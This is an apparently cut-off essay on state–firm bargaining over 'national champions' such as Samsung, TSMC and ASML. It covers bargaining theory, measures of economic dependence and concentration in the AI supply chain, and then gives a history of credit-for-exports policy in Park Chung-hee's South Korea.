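# National champions their states cannot spare: from TSMC and Samsung to frontier AI firms

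## What a national champion is and how it bargains with its state

A national champion is a firm that a state favours or protects because it sees the firm's success as a national interest. Governments have given such firms cheap credit, subsidies, public contracts and protection from foreign buyers, and have expected exports, jobs, technology or political loyalty in return. Examples include the South Korean electronics group Samsung, the European aircraft maker Airbus and the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC. Some champions grow so important that their own governments find it hard to punish them, let them fail or let them leave. Frontier AI firms, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, may also reach that position, and the older cases supply much of the evidence on whether they will.

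The Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, considers the idea of national champions populist. It describes champions as large for-profit corporations that governments favour and expect to promote their political interests in return. Governments have nevertheless returned to the idea. Cambridge Judge Business School's *National Champions Redux* mentions a Dutch programme to create one "ASML-like company" in each of ten technology sectors (ASML is the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines), an Indonesian attempt to merge smaller ride-hailing firms through the sovereign wealth fund, and a review of EU merger guidelines meant to make room for European champions. In the United States, the Trump administration let Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel but insisted on a "golden share", which gives a government special rights over a company's decisions. Britain has named eight priority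 sectors, but with little money or impetus behind them.

### Large, favoured, irreplaceable

People often use "national champion" for any company that seems too important to lose, and this runs together three different properties.

A firm is large if its sales, payroll or tax bill is large relative to the economy around it. Size gives a firm political weight but does not necessarily make it hard to do without. If a supermarket chain with many employees closed, competitors would take over many of its shops and staff. A firm is favoured if the state has chosen to help it, and governments can favour firms that are small or hardly exist yet, as the Dutch programme does.

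A firm is strategically indispensable if losing it would do serious harm that no other supplier could make up for in time. Such a firm may be quite small. A company that makes a cheap part for every engine has a stronger hold on its customers than a supermarket does if nobody else can produce the part for three years. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, explains why price is a poor guide to indispensability. Inputs at the start of a supply chain usually make up a small share of the final product's cost, so a rise in their price barely matters to the buyer, but losing them stops production.

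Akimitsu also measures how concentrated the suppliers of each input to AI are, using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' market shares and gives a pure monopoly 10,000. The machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000 and advanced chip packaging scores 8,100. Use of frontier AI models, spread over a dozen providers, scores about 1,150, well below the 1,800 at which US agencies call a market highly concentrated. On this evidence, AI developers are easier to replace than some of their suppliers. However, the index reflects only current use, and a government that has built one firm's model into its systems could take longer to switch than the market shares suggest.

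A government can decide to stop favouring a firm, but a firm is indispensable because the state lacks adequate alternatives, and changing that takes years and money. In most of the cases below, the trouble began when a state either kept assuming it could control a favoured firm that had also become indispensable, or mistook a merely large firm for an indispensable one.

### Leverage and outside options

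Leverage is the ability to get concessions because a breakdown in talks would hurt the other side more. It comes mainly from a party's outside option, which is what the party is left with if talks fail. Game Theory 101, an online lecture course, explains that the better your alternative, the larger the share your opponent must offer to keep you from taking it.

Suppose that cooperation between a state and its champion is worth 100, counting the firm's profits plus the taxes, exports and know-how the state gets. If talks fail, the state can still obtain 20, perhaps by backing a weaker rival, and the firm can obtain 50, perhaps by expanding abroad. Neither will accept less than it could get without a deal. That accounts for 70, so the two are bargaining over the remaining 30, which Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, calls the net surplus. If the parties are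 equally patient and equally willing to run risks, the natural outcome is an even split. Each adds 15 to its outside option, so the firm ends with 65 and the state with 35.

If the state now denies the firm a licence it needs for its business abroad, the firm's outside option drops from 50 to 10. The two outside options then add up to 30, which leaves 70 to split equally. The firm gets 10 + 35 = 45 and the state gets 20 + 35 = 55. Cooperation is still worth 100, but the state has gained 20 from the firm by making the firm's alternative worse.

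If *V* is the value of cooperation, *s* the state's outside option and *f* the firm's, the state's share is (*V* + *s* − *f*) / 2. For a given *V*, this share depends only on the gap between the two outside options, so the state gains as much by raising its own option by 10, for instance by paying for a second supplier, as by cutting the firm's by 10. The firm can increase its own share by gaining plants and customers abroad, which raises *f*, or by becoming harder to replace at home, which lowers *s*.

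Bank rescues show this in practice. *Structural power and bank bailouts* compares how Britain, the United States, France and Germany designed their rescues. In Britain, a bank that earned most of its revenue abroad blocked the government's preferred plan, an industry-wide recapitalisation. The biggest American banks were less able to resist because, as Duck of Minerva's *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics* points out, they make most of their money in the United States and depend on the goodwill of its authorities. The state depends on them as well. The banks differed in how well they could do without their home government's approval.

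Muthoo shows that the more patient side in a negotiation gets more, and that a party can make itself more patient by preparing. A union can build up a strike fund. Before taking on the miners' union, Margaret Thatcher's government had Britain's Coal Board stockpile a year's worth of coal.

This arithmetic assumes that the 20 and the 50 are what the parties receive while the dispute lasts, or what they fall back on if some outside event ends the talks. If a party can collect its outside option only by leaving for good, many bargaining models predict that the option affects the deal only when it is worth more than what the party would have got anyway. Two equally patient parties would then split the 100 evenly, and gaining or losing an option of 50 would not change the firm's share. An option of 60 would get it exactly 60. The version in the example probably fits most disputes between states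 and champions, since a company with its engineers and factories in one country can rarely leave all at once, and the two sides keep dealing with each other, on poor terms, while they argue. But the other version is a good reason to discount a firm's talk of moving abroad when the move would leave it worse off than the deal on offer.

A firm knows its foreign prospects better than the ministry does, so governments often cannot tell whether it would pursue them. Muthoo treats costly delays such as strikes as a way for one side to credibly communicate what the other cannot observe. Some long standoffs between states and champions may be delays of this kind.

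### Threats that a state can carry out

Both sides can plan around a licence denial that has already happened, but when the state only threatens one, the firm has to decide whether to believe the threat. Slantchev (2005), in *Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment*, defines credible commitment as the ability to make credible promises and threats.

Suppose that in the first version of the example, where the state's outside option is 20 and the firm's is 50, the state threatens to close the firm. Closure would leave the firm with nothing, but the state would lose jobs, tax revenue and supplies that other industries rely on, and its own result would fall from 20 to −40. If talks fail, the state will therefore leave the firm open. The firm can work this out too, so it ignores the threat, and the split stays at 65 for the firm and 35 for the state. Even if the state could bind itself to go through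 with closure, the formula would give it only 30, less than it had before the threat. The central weakness of a state that faces an indispensable firm is that the heaviest penalty the law allows is also the one that would harm the state most.

Smaller penalties are more credible, because a fine, a delayed approval or the prosecution of one executive does the state little harm. A government can also leave the decision to people who do not have to weigh the economic damage, such as a court or an independent regulator. Or it can make backing down more damaging for itself, which strengthens its position. *Commitment Tactics* (Muthoo, 2009) gives the example of a government that makes public statements before trade talks so that voters will permit few concessions. The idea goes back to Thomas Schelling's 1960 work, from which Muthoo takes the case of union officials who stir up their members around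 wage negotiations. If both sides commit themselves to incompatible demands, however, the result is deadlock.

In industrial policy, economists use "discipline" to mean conditions that a state attaches to its support and is willing to enforce with penalties. According to the IMF's *Industrial Policy and the Growth Strategy Trilemma*, companies that accept US chip subsidies must not invest in new advanced chip capacity in China for ten years and must commit to affordable childcare. These conditions amount to discipline only if Washington would punish a company whose factories it has paid to attract. Lenders make a similar judgment about the state when they charge a champion low interest because they believe the state will rescue it, though it has never promised to. Economists call that belief an implicit guarantee, and a government may find it hard to dispel by denying it.

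### From trade dependence to chokepoints

The idea that trade creates this kind of power predates the bargaining models. The economist Albert Hirschman set it out in 1945 in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, a study of how Nazi Germany had arranged its trade to gain a hold over its neighbours. As Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) summarise his argument in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, trade can benefit both sides unequally, and that inequality creates power. If a small country sells most of its exports to a large one, and those purchases matter little to the large country, a break in trade would hurt the small country far more. Hirschman also described a "supply effect", in which a country uses trade to build reserves and reliable sources of supply, and so improves its own outside option. A column on interest.co.nz, a New Zealand site, applies this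 idea to today's stockpiling of rare earths.

Hirschman was thinking of pairs of countries, while Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, look at whole networks. They argue that companies seeking economies of scale and low transaction costs tend to route payments, data and goods through a few hubs, and that new users then join the hubs that already have the most users. This can happen without anyone intending a political result. A state with legal authority over a hub can still use it to watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, or to cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, the state also needs suitable laws and agencies. The United States and its allies could do both in financial messaging. Over the internet, Farrell and Newman argue, the United States could collect information but lacked the domestic institutions to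 shut other states out.

From here on, a chokepoint means a step in a supply chain that one or very few suppliers control and that others cannot easily replace. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a paper on Hungary's electric-vehicle battery industry, argues that a supplier holds a chokepoint only if it controls the sole route for a critical input. Buyers who spread their orders across suppliers are safer but lose efficiency.

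*A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton et al., 2026) formalizes this with a model in which a dominant country threatens to exclude a foreign firm or government from future dealings. The target complies as long as it would lose less by giving in than by being excluded, which limits what the dominant country can demand. Threats are stronger when the country combines them, so that defiance on one matter brings exclusion from credit, technology and markets at once. The inputs best suited to such threats are widely used, valuable to the target and hard to substitute, which is close to the definition of indispensability above.

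Clayton and colleagues find that a supplier's power does not rise in proportion to its market share. A supplier that controls 95 percent of an input is far stronger than one that controls 85 percent, because if it withholds everything, buyers have only 5 percent of the supply left instead of 15 percent. They argue that a rival with even a tenth of the market lets a medium-sized economy withstand much of the pressure. They cite Russia, which built its own payment system after 2014 and then felt the financial sanctions of 2022 less than many expected. Russia also had other protections, so the example is more an illustration than proof. For a government worried about one firm, a modest second supplier may therefore be worth much more than its sales suggest.

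This theory mostly concerns pressure on foreigners, over whom the dominant country has no direct legal control. A state has legal control over its own champion, which gives it more tools, but it also bears much of the damage from using them. If the champion holds a chokepoint, the state's influence abroad depends partly on the firm's health, so hurting the firm weakens the state's own outside option. Other governments may press the same firm through its suppliers and customers. Clayton and colleagues find that dominant countries can gain by credibly limiting their demands, because targets that fear coercion build alternatives. A domestic firm that fears its own government has the same reason to move its money, patents and staff elsewhere.

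### The firms and their states

The table summarizes the bargain between each firm and its state. Most of these states used several tools, and the last column gives the most important. A policy loan is credit that a government directs to chosen firms at below-market interest. Launch aid is government finance for developing an aircraft, which the maker repays through a levy on any sales.

| Firm | State | What the state needed from the firm | What the firm needed from the state | The state's main tool |
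|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | South Korea | Exports, later memory chips | Credit, later leniency towards the controlling family | Policy loans, later prosecution and pardons |
| Daewoo | South Korea | Exports and jobs | Continued credit | Control over bank lending |
| Nokia | Finland | Exports, research and tax revenue | Engineers and research support | Public research funding |
| Airbus | France, Germany, Britain and Spain | A European maker of large airliners | Money to develop new aircraft | Launch aid |
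| Boeing | United States | Airliner exports and military aircraft | Safety certificates and defence orders | Certification and prosecution |
| Alstom | France | Trains, turbines and jobs | Rescue money and orders | State shareholding |
| Alibaba | China | Online commerce and jobs | Freedom to expand | Antitrust enforcement |
| Ant Group | China | Payments and small loans | Financial licences and approval to list its shares | Financial regulation |
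| Huawei | China | Telecoms equipment and chips free of foreign control | Credit, home orders and help against US sanctions | State finance and purchasing |
| ASML | Netherlands | Technology, exports and skilled jobs | Skilled migrants, housing and transport | Export licences |
| TSMC | Taiwan | Exports and the world's reliance on the island's chips | Capital at the start, then power, water and engineers | Founding investment, later limits on moving its newest technology abroad |

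## Measuring how much a country depends on one firm

Asia Business Daily's *Blue House*, a news report from May 2026, quotes a spokesperson for South Korea's president who put Samsung Electronics' revenue at 12.5 percent of GDP. GDP adds up firms' value added (each firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms), not their revenue, so the figure does not mean that Samsung makes up an eighth of the economy.

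### Sales and value added

In a hypothetical country with a GDP of 100, a firm makes and sells goods worth 20 a year. It spends 9 on imported parts and materials and 6 on supplies from other domestic companies. The remaining 5 covers its wages, taxes and profits, so the firm contributes 5 percent of GDP, although its sales equal 20 percent. Its domestic suppliers add at most 6 more, so together they account for no more than 11 percent.

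Adding up sales also counts the same goods more than once. If a chip maker sells a chip for 5 and the buyer puts it in a phone that sells for 20, the two firms' sales total 25, but the economy has produced a phone worth 20. *How production networks amplify economic growth* (2018) points out that the ratios of sales to GDP across an economy sum to more than 1, so they cannot be shares of GDP. Multinationals' published revenue exceeds their contribution to GDP by even more, because it includes goods made in their foreign factories.

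The same thing happens with a country's total exports. The Straits Times' *South Korea’s exports top US$1 trillion for first time on chip boom* gives a government projection of $1.17 trillion for 2026, equal to 62 percent of an economy of $1.88 trillion. Korea sells a smaller share of its output abroad than that, because its exports contain imported oil, naphtha and chipmaking equipment, as a trade ministry official acknowledged.

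### What the ratio of sales to GDP is good for

Economists call sales divided by GDP the firm's Domar weight and use it to estimate how much GDP would fall if the firm became less productive. According to Hulten's theorem, which Charles Hulten published in 1978, the percentage fall in GDP is the Domar weight times the percentage fall in the firm's productivity. For the invented firm, a 10 percent fall in productivity would reduce GDP by 0.2 × 10 = 2 percent.

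Sales matter here, rather than value added, because the firm gets less out of its supplies as well as its staff. Suppose it keeps all its staff and buys the same 15 of supplies, but its output falls 10 percent, from 20 to 18. Its value added drops from 5 to 3, so the economy loses 2. Multiplying the 10 percent by the firm's 5 percent share of GDP would give a loss of only 0.5.

Elliott and Jackson (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, prove a version of the theorem for the world economy, assuming that nobody else can make the product at the same price. If another producer can, buyers switch, and the Domar weight is only an upper limit on the loss. The weight therefore overstates a country's exposure to a large firm with good competitors.

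Hulten's formula can also badly understate the exposure, because it is exact only for small shocks. It treats the Domar weight as fixed. But if buyers cannot easily do without a product, its price climbs as it becomes scarce, they spend more on it, and the weight grows as the shock deepens. David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi worked out a correction for larger shocks in 2019, which *Sandpile Economics* (2026) sets beside Hulten's formula. Suppose the invented firm's weight rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.3 while its productivity falls by 10 percent. The average weight is 0.25, so the economy loses about 2.5 percent, where Hulten's formula gives 2. If productivity falls by 30 percent and the weight climbs steadily to 0.5, the average is 0.35 and the loss is about 10.5 percent, where the formula gives 6. If buyers have good substitutes, the weight shrinks and the formula overstates the loss.

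Even the corrected formula assumes that prices adjust and that buyers can look for other sources. Elliott and Jackson argue that this often does not happen in the first months after a disruption, since a car maker that loses a custom part can build only as many cars as it has parts. They illustrate the difference with a 5 percent shock to integrated circuits, a market of about $500 billion. In the long run, chips cost about 5 percent more to make, a loss of $25 billion. All the goods that contain chips are worth about $5 trillion, and in the short run 5 percent of them are not made, a loss of $250 billion.

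The $250 billion figure is an upper limit, because some manufacturers can use another supplier's chip and rising prices eventually steer the remaining chips to the most valuable products. The figure is also for a shock to an entire industry. Losing one firm could do that much damage only if it were effectively the only supplier of an essential part.

Elliott and Jackson quote the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers on the same problem. Electricity is about 4 percent of the economy, so an economist relying on that share would expect losing 80 percent of it to reduce output by around 3 percent, but very little would get made. They also cite research on the 2011 earthquake in Japan, which estimated that the disaster reduced GDP growth by 0.47 percentage points, including its effects on customers and suppliers elsewhere. The stricken area alone accounted for less than 0.1 points.

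*Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. When firms have only partial information, a shock's initial effect depends on how central a sector is in the network of suppliers and customers, which no longer matches its Domar weight. A shock to a sector with small sales can therefore do considerable harm. Elliott and Jackson conclude that a country has the most power over another when it can halt a small domestic industry that supplies large industries abroad. Their example is China's production of rare-earth metals and magnets. A finance ministry that ranked firms by sales would miss such an industry.

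### Ordinary good and bad years

A champion also affects the economy when nothing has gone badly wrong. In a country of many small firms, one firm's bad year usually coincides with another's good one, and the two cancel out. Xavier Gabaix argued in 2011 that this stops working when a few firms are very large, an idea known as the granular hypothesis. If the firms' shocks are independent of each other, they give GDP a volatility of

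σ(GDP) = √ Σ (Sᵢ / Y)² σᵢ²

where *Sᵢ* is the sales of firm *i*, *Y* is GDP and *σᵢ* is the volatility of the firm's productivity growth, measured as a standard deviation. A firm with a weight of 0.2 and a volatility of 12 percent contributes 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 percentage points, enough to turn 2 percent growth into a small contraction.

The weights are squared, so concentration matters a great deal. A hundred equal firms with the same combined weight of 0.2, each with a volatility of 12 percent, would contribute only 0.24 percentage points.

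Economists dispute how much of the fluctuation in real economies comes from shocks to individual large firms. *Revisiting Granular Models of Firm Growth* (Moran, Secchi and Bouchaud, 2024) applies Gabaix's mathematics inside companies, treating a firm as a collection of business units, as he treats a country as a collection of firms. The paper finds that volatility falls only slowly with size among listed US companies. A firm a hundred times larger than another is still about 40 percent as volatile, where simple diversification would make it 10 percent as volatile. This helps Gabaix's case, because very large firms still have large shocks. But his model predicts more companies with extreme volatility than the data contain, and it fails to explain why even the largest firms have so many extreme years.

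Mandel and Veetil (2026), in *Shock Propagation and Macroeconomic Fluctuations*, question the standard calculation more directly, because it lets the economy adjust fully to each shock before the next one arrives. In reality, new shocks arrive while earlier ones are still passing from supplier to customer, and many of them partly cancel. When Mandel and Veetil simulated this on a reconstructed network of US firms, volatility was about a tenth of what the standard calculation gives. If the same factor applied to the invented firm, its 2.4 points would shrink to about a quarter of a point.

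The factor may not carry over to other economies. The simulation has no households or inventories, and in earlier models where unsold stock piles up, slow adjustment made firms' shocks matter more. The results differ partly because the earlier work measured the level of output, while Mandel and Veetil measure its growth. Samsung is also far larger relative to Korea's economy than any US company is relative to the US economy. The result is therefore a good reason to doubt that individual firms cause most booms and slumps in the United States, but a weaker reason to doubt that Samsung's bad years show up in Korean GDP. It does not show what would happen if a champion stopped producing.

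### Exports, share prices, jobs, tax and research

In public, governments more often cite a firm's share of something they care about. On 17 May 2026, when Samsung's main union was threatening to strike, Prime Minister Kim Min-seok said the company accounted for 22.8 percent of South Korea's exports and 26 percent of its stock market, and had more than 120,000 employees and 1,700 suppliers (Jin, Kim and Lee, 2026, *South Korea says it will pursue all options to avoid Samsung strike*).

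A firm's share of exports shows roughly how much of a country's foreign income depends on it. The share is based on gross sales, so it includes the value of imported parts and moves with prices. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Exports rise, but polarization and major firm reliance grow* (2026) puts the ten largest exporters at 39.0 percent of Korean exports in 2025, the highest since the series began in 2010. In the first quarter of 2026 their share was 50.1 percent, up from 36.6 percent a year earlier, according to WAM's *Top 10 Korean businesses account for more than half of exports* (2026). The main cause was a steep rise in the price of memory chips as companies built data centres for AI. Korea became more exposed to a fall in chip prices during that year, but Samsung did not become any harder to replace.

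A firm's share of the stock market reflects what investors expect it to earn worldwide, including profits that will go to foreign shareholders. That share can halve in a few months without any factory closing. It still matters politically, because 4.5 million Koreans own Samsung shares, according to the presidential spokesperson.

A country can depend on a firm much less for jobs than for exports. Samsung's 120,000 employees are roughly one in 430 of South Korea's 51.6 million people. The trade ministry official in the Straits Times report said that chip makers have short supply chains and employ relatively few workers compared with makers of cars or ships. He regretted that the profits had not reached suppliers. Losing a chip maker would therefore damage the trade balance more than employment, while the reverse could be true of a shipyard.

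A firm's share of tax receipts shows how much revenue the government could lose if the firm declined. Because governments tax profits, that share varies more than sales do, and one good year can make a treasury look more dependent than it is. The firm's share of business research spending is a better guide to the long run. If one company employs most of a country's specialists in a field, its decline can scatter them, and the country may then struggle to start a successor. Finland had this worry about Nokia.

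Kim also said that a one-day stoppage at Samsung's chip factory could cost up to 1 trillion won, or about $668 million. Asia Business Daily's *Prime Minister Kim* explains his larger figure of up to 100 trillion won. Chips go through hundreds of steps in sequence, so even a short halt could force the company to discard everything on the line, and restarting could take months.

The prime minister's daily estimate is close to Samsung's average daily revenue, which is about $640 million if its annual revenue equals 12.5 percent of a $1.88 trillion economy. The estimate therefore looks like a measure of lost sales, though the government may have calculated it another way. For a short strike, lost sales would overstate the loss to GDP, since the company could save some materials and sell some chips later. If it had to throw away half-finished wafers, the materials would be lost too, and sales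 would be the better measure.

Other estimates do not settle the matter. The Korea Herald's *Samsung faces first full-scale strike in years as debate intensifies* quotes an economist, Song Heon-jae, who had given the same figure of 1 trillion won a day some days earlier. He also spoke of tens of billions of won a minute, or at least 14 trillion a day. Industry estimates of 20 to 30 trillion won for the planned 18-day strike work out at about 1.1 to 1.7 trillion a day. The 100 trillion won, which would be about 3.6 percent of GDP, is a worst case that Kim gave while pressing both sides to settle.

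### Replaceability and concentration

All these measures describe how much a country would lose while a firm was out of action. The total loss also depends on how long others take to fill the gap. If losing one firm cuts GDP by 3 percent until competitors fill the gap three months later, the country loses 0.75 percent of a year's GDP. If losing another firm cuts GDP by only 1 percent but nobody can replace it for three years, the country loses 3 percent of a year's GDP, four times as much.

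Replacement time is hard to observe before a firm fails, so economists often use market concentration instead. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the suppliers' squared market shares. A score is easier to picture as the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce it, which is 10,000 (a monopoly's score) divided by the market's score. The table applies this to estimates that Akimitsu compiled for the AI supply chain as of July 2026.

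| Step in the supply chain | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier AI models | 19% (one developer) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms together) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |
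| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |

High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that sits next to an AI processor. Packaging joins the two into one working unit, and extreme-ultraviolet lithography prints the finest circuits. Akimitsu errs on the low side by leaving out the squared shares of small suppliers when a source groups them together.

The table measures how much the world's chip buyers need TSMC or ASML, not how much Taiwan or the Netherlands needs them. For TSMC, both kinds of dependence are likely to be high, since Taiwan makes 92 percent of the most advanced logic chips, the processors that do the computing, and sells them abroad. Samsung's customers for high-bandwidth memory have more choice than South Korea does. They can also buy from SK Hynix and Micron, the only other suppliers, while South Korea relies on Samsung for more than a fifth of its exports.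 SK Hynix is also Korean, but it exported $70.9 billion in the year to June 2026, against Samsung's $200.9 billion, according to Yonhap's *Samsung wins groundbreaking award as exports top $200 billion*.

Concentration can also be a poor guide to replacement time. Gallium and lithography have almost the same score, but new supplies of gallium would be much easier to find. Gallium is a by-product of aluminium refining, and Western refineries already process ore that contains it. Akimitsu cites an assessment that existing ore streams could yield five times current production if refiners installed the equipment to recover the metal. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped making gallium because Chinese producers were cheaper. Rare-earth processing scores lower than gallium, at 8,100, but Akimitsu considers it one of the hardest bottlenecks to get around because substitutes perform far worse.

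Akimitsu notes that market share does not necessarily give a firm power over price if new firms can enter easily or the buyer is powerful. The data also vary in quality. His figure for frontier models comes from a single day's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Companies and governments that buy directly from an AI developer may use a very different mix.

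The result also depends on whether one counts firms or countries. Frontier models score only about 490 when grouped by the organisation that released them. When they are grouped by that organisation's nationality, the score rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, although the 2026 figure covers only part of the year. Almost all of that concentration is in the United States and China. The US government could lose one American developer and still have others, but a government that wanted a frontier model from neither country would have very few suppliers.

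## Credit in exchange for exports in Park Chung-hee's Korea

South Korea came to depend on Samsung over decades in which the government decided which companies could borrow. Park Chung-hee, a major general who took power in a coup in May 1961 and ruled until his assassination in 1979, steered cheap credit to the family-controlled business groups known as chaebol and expected exports in return. His government is the standard example of a state that disciplined its champions, but scholars disagree about how often it enforced its conditions.

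### The bargain of 1961

Lee Byung-chul, Samsung's founder, had made his fortune in trade, sugar and textiles, and by the late 1950s he was reputedly the richest man in South Korea. According to The Korea Times (2014), he was in Tokyo when the army seized power and learned there that he headed the new regime's list of businessmen to investigate for corruption. After some thought, he returned to Seoul and met Park.

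Under a law against "illicit wealth accumulation", the junta arrested hundreds of businessmen or seized their assets. According to Kang's *Crony Capitalism* (2002), the thirteen men with the largest fines were the only Koreans the junta allowed to go abroad to seek loans. They returned with policy proposals, including one for an industrial port at Ulsan, which the government began at once. Many of the fined businessmen agreed to invest in factories for Park's first five-year plan instead of paying, and the government lent them the money to do it. The junta had hoped to collect the fines as shares and so nationalise the factories, but when the plants were finished, the owners paid in cash and kept control.

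Park also had weak alternatives. The economy was in crisis, the United States was withholding $25 million in aid to press him to hold elections, and he had failed to raise money in Europe. Few Koreans had run a large factory. Park could jail the few who had, but that would have left nobody to build the plants.

### How the state controlled credit

The 1961 law also ended private ownership of the commercial banks, which the junta treated as part of the illicit wealth. Choi and Levchenko (2021), in *The Long-Term Effects of Industrial Policy*, report that the government held controlling stakes of 35 to 60 percent in the banks through the 1970s. From 1962 the government also decided who could borrow abroad and guaranteed the loans it approved, so foreign banks lent to Korean firms almost as if they were lending to the Korean state.

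Companies without such access borrowed from informal lenders on the "curb market" at 30 to 40 percent a year in the 1970s. With inflation at about 14.5 percent, a 35 percent loan had a real interest rate of around 18 percent. The approved foreign loans had an average rate of 9 percent in dollars, or about 1 percent after American inflation. If the exchange rate kept pace with prices, a firm with an approved loan saved about $17 a year on every $100 it borrowed. The average foreign loan to a manufacturer between 1973 and 1979 was $51 million in 2015 dollars, so the firm saved almost $9 million in the first year.

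Domestic banks also made policy loans. According to *Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane 2025), these loans made up half of all domestic credit and carried interest rates about 5 percentage points lower than ordinary loans. Until 1973 the government offered at least 38 kinds of export incentives on nearly the same terms in every industry. An exporter with a foreign order could borrow against it at low interest and import materials free of most restrictions. From the mid-1960s Park chaired monthly meetings where ministers and leading exporters compared results with the year's targets, and exporters could complain about obstacles in front of the officials responsible.

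### Why exports made a good yardstick

A ministry that hands out cheap loans needs to know which borrowers use them well, and borrowers have good reason to mislead it. Profits at home are a poor guide, because a company with tariff protection and subsidised credit can make money while producing badly. Exports were a better test, because an American department store could buy its shirts from Taiwan or Hong Kong instead. Park could not force it to buy Korean ones, and a chaebol could not win the sale by bribing an official in Seoul. Exports also earned the dollars that Korea needed to repay its foreign loans.

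Judging firms by their exports had a weakness because it counted sales but not costs. A firm that spent 100 to make goods and sold them abroad for 90 would still come out 5 ahead if those exports qualified it for loans that saved it 15 in interest, and the ministry would consider it a successful exporter.

Firms also lied about their trade figures. Kang interviewed a man who had worked in the chairman's office of one of the largest chaebol and said he made up figures to match whatever the chairman wanted. It is hard to tell from one interview how common this was. Importing countries kept their own records of what arrived from Korea, so fabrication large enough to explain the country's export growth would have been visible abroad. A single group could more easily pass off false figures when competing for loans.

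### Rival groups and their cost

A state that depends on one exporter cannot easily penalise it for poor results. *From catch-up to frontier* (2024) describes how the Korean government instead gave loans, favourable rules and publicly funded research to several firms competing in the same market. In the bargaining example used earlier, a second group able to take over the project might raise the state's outside option from 20 to 40, which would raise its share from 35 to 45.

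Keeping several groups in each industry was expensive. In 1979 Korea's three makers of passenger cars used 48.6 percent of their combined capacity, and Saehan, which belonged to the Daewoo group, used less than a quarter of its own. Kang treats such figures as evidence that the state could not restrain the chaebol, but some idle capacity also came with having another firm to switch to. Park's officials do not seem to have seen it that way, because they tried repeatedly from 1963 to merge the car makers into one. A merger would have saved capital but left them without an alternative. In 1980 the government ordered Hyundai's car business to merge with Saehan and told Kia to stop making cars, and that plan failed too.

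### The debt freeze of 1972 and the drive into heavy industry

By early 1972 many companies could not repay their debts to informal lenders in the curb market. The chairman of the Federation of Korean Industries, the chaebol's lobby, met Park twice in June to ask for help. On 3 August Park issued an emergency decree that cancelled the existing contracts between firms and these lenders. Firms had to report their curb-market debts, which totalled 30.1 percent of all domestic credit. The decree capped interest at 8 percent and gave firms three years' grace, followed by five years to repay. Lenders could take shares in the borrower instead. For a firm that owed 100 at 35 percent, yearly interest fell from 35 to 8, and the lender lost the difference.

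Firms with more debt received more relief, regardless of how much they had exported. Kang therefore regards the decree as a reward for the worst-managed companies. Choi and Levchenko instead emphasize the world downturn that followed the end of the dollar's link to gold in 1971, which raised borrowing costs for good and bad firms alike. On either account, the chaebol learned from the decree that Park would not let many of them fail together.

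Five months later Park announced the heavy and chemical industry drive, mainly for military reasons. In 1969 President Nixon had declared that the United States would no longer directly defend its Asian allies, while North Korea was building up its arms industry. Park's planners chose steel, nonferrous metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals, partly because they were needed to make weapons and partly because Japan had succeeded with similar choices. Foreign lenders were doubtful. In 1969 the World Bank had helped to block a Korean steel mill, arguing that the country had no comparative advantage in steel.

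The government now concentrated its support, previously offered to exporters in general, on the chosen industries. Firms in those industries could choose a five-year tax holiday, an 8 percent tax credit on machinery or special depreciation, and they paid little or no duty on imported equipment. Exports remained the goal. The Korea Economic Institute's *Industrial Policy* quotes Park's target of $10 billion in exports a year by the early 1980s. Planners wanted heavy industry to supply half of all exports by 1980, and it was supplying more than half by 1983.

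The state could judge from a shirt maker's export orders within months whether it deserved its loan, but a shipyard or petrochemical plant took years to build before it sold anything. Only a few business groups could take on such projects, and they grew quickly. At least 114 of the 206 subsidiaries that the ten largest chaebol owned in 1984 dated from the 1970s.

### Two owners who lost companies

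In 1966 it emerged that a Samsung company building a large fertiliser plant at Ulsan had smuggled in a chemical used to make saccharin, under cover of its imports for the plant. After a public outcry, Lee Byung-chul gave the state a majority of the fertiliser company's shares and stopped running Samsung for a time. The plant opened under state control.

Chun Doo-hwan, the general who ruled after Park, went further with Kukje, the seventh-largest chaebol, which had 38,000 employees. Its president, Yang Chung-mo, offended Chun by refusing to give large sums to the Ilhae Foundation, which Chun had created, and to a state-backed rural movement. In 1985 the state-controlled banks stopped lending to Kukje and refused to honour its cheques. Within weeks it was bankrupt, and the government broke it up. Kukje's heavy debts made this possible, but every other chaebol was heavily indebted too, so debt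 does not explain why Chun chose Kukje.

Neither owner lost his company for missing an export target. The state could punish owners for political reasons with the same tools it used to enforce export targets. Kang reports that businessmen who gave politicians too little money could find their loans called in, their taxes audited or their subsidy applications refused. Kim Hyung-wook, a former head of Park's intelligence service, told the US Congress in 1977 that Park had destroyed or taken over a string of firms whose owners were not loyal enough. They included Shinjin, the car maker around which Park had once tried to unite the industry. Kim had turned against Park by then, so his account needs some caution.

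The two cases also show that a state can make a heavy penalty credible by taking a firm from its owner instead of closing it, because the factories keep running. This works only if the state, or other groups with enough money and engineers, can manage the factories. Finding someone to take over the seventh-largest group in 1985 was much easier than it would have been for the largest.

### Who held the leverage

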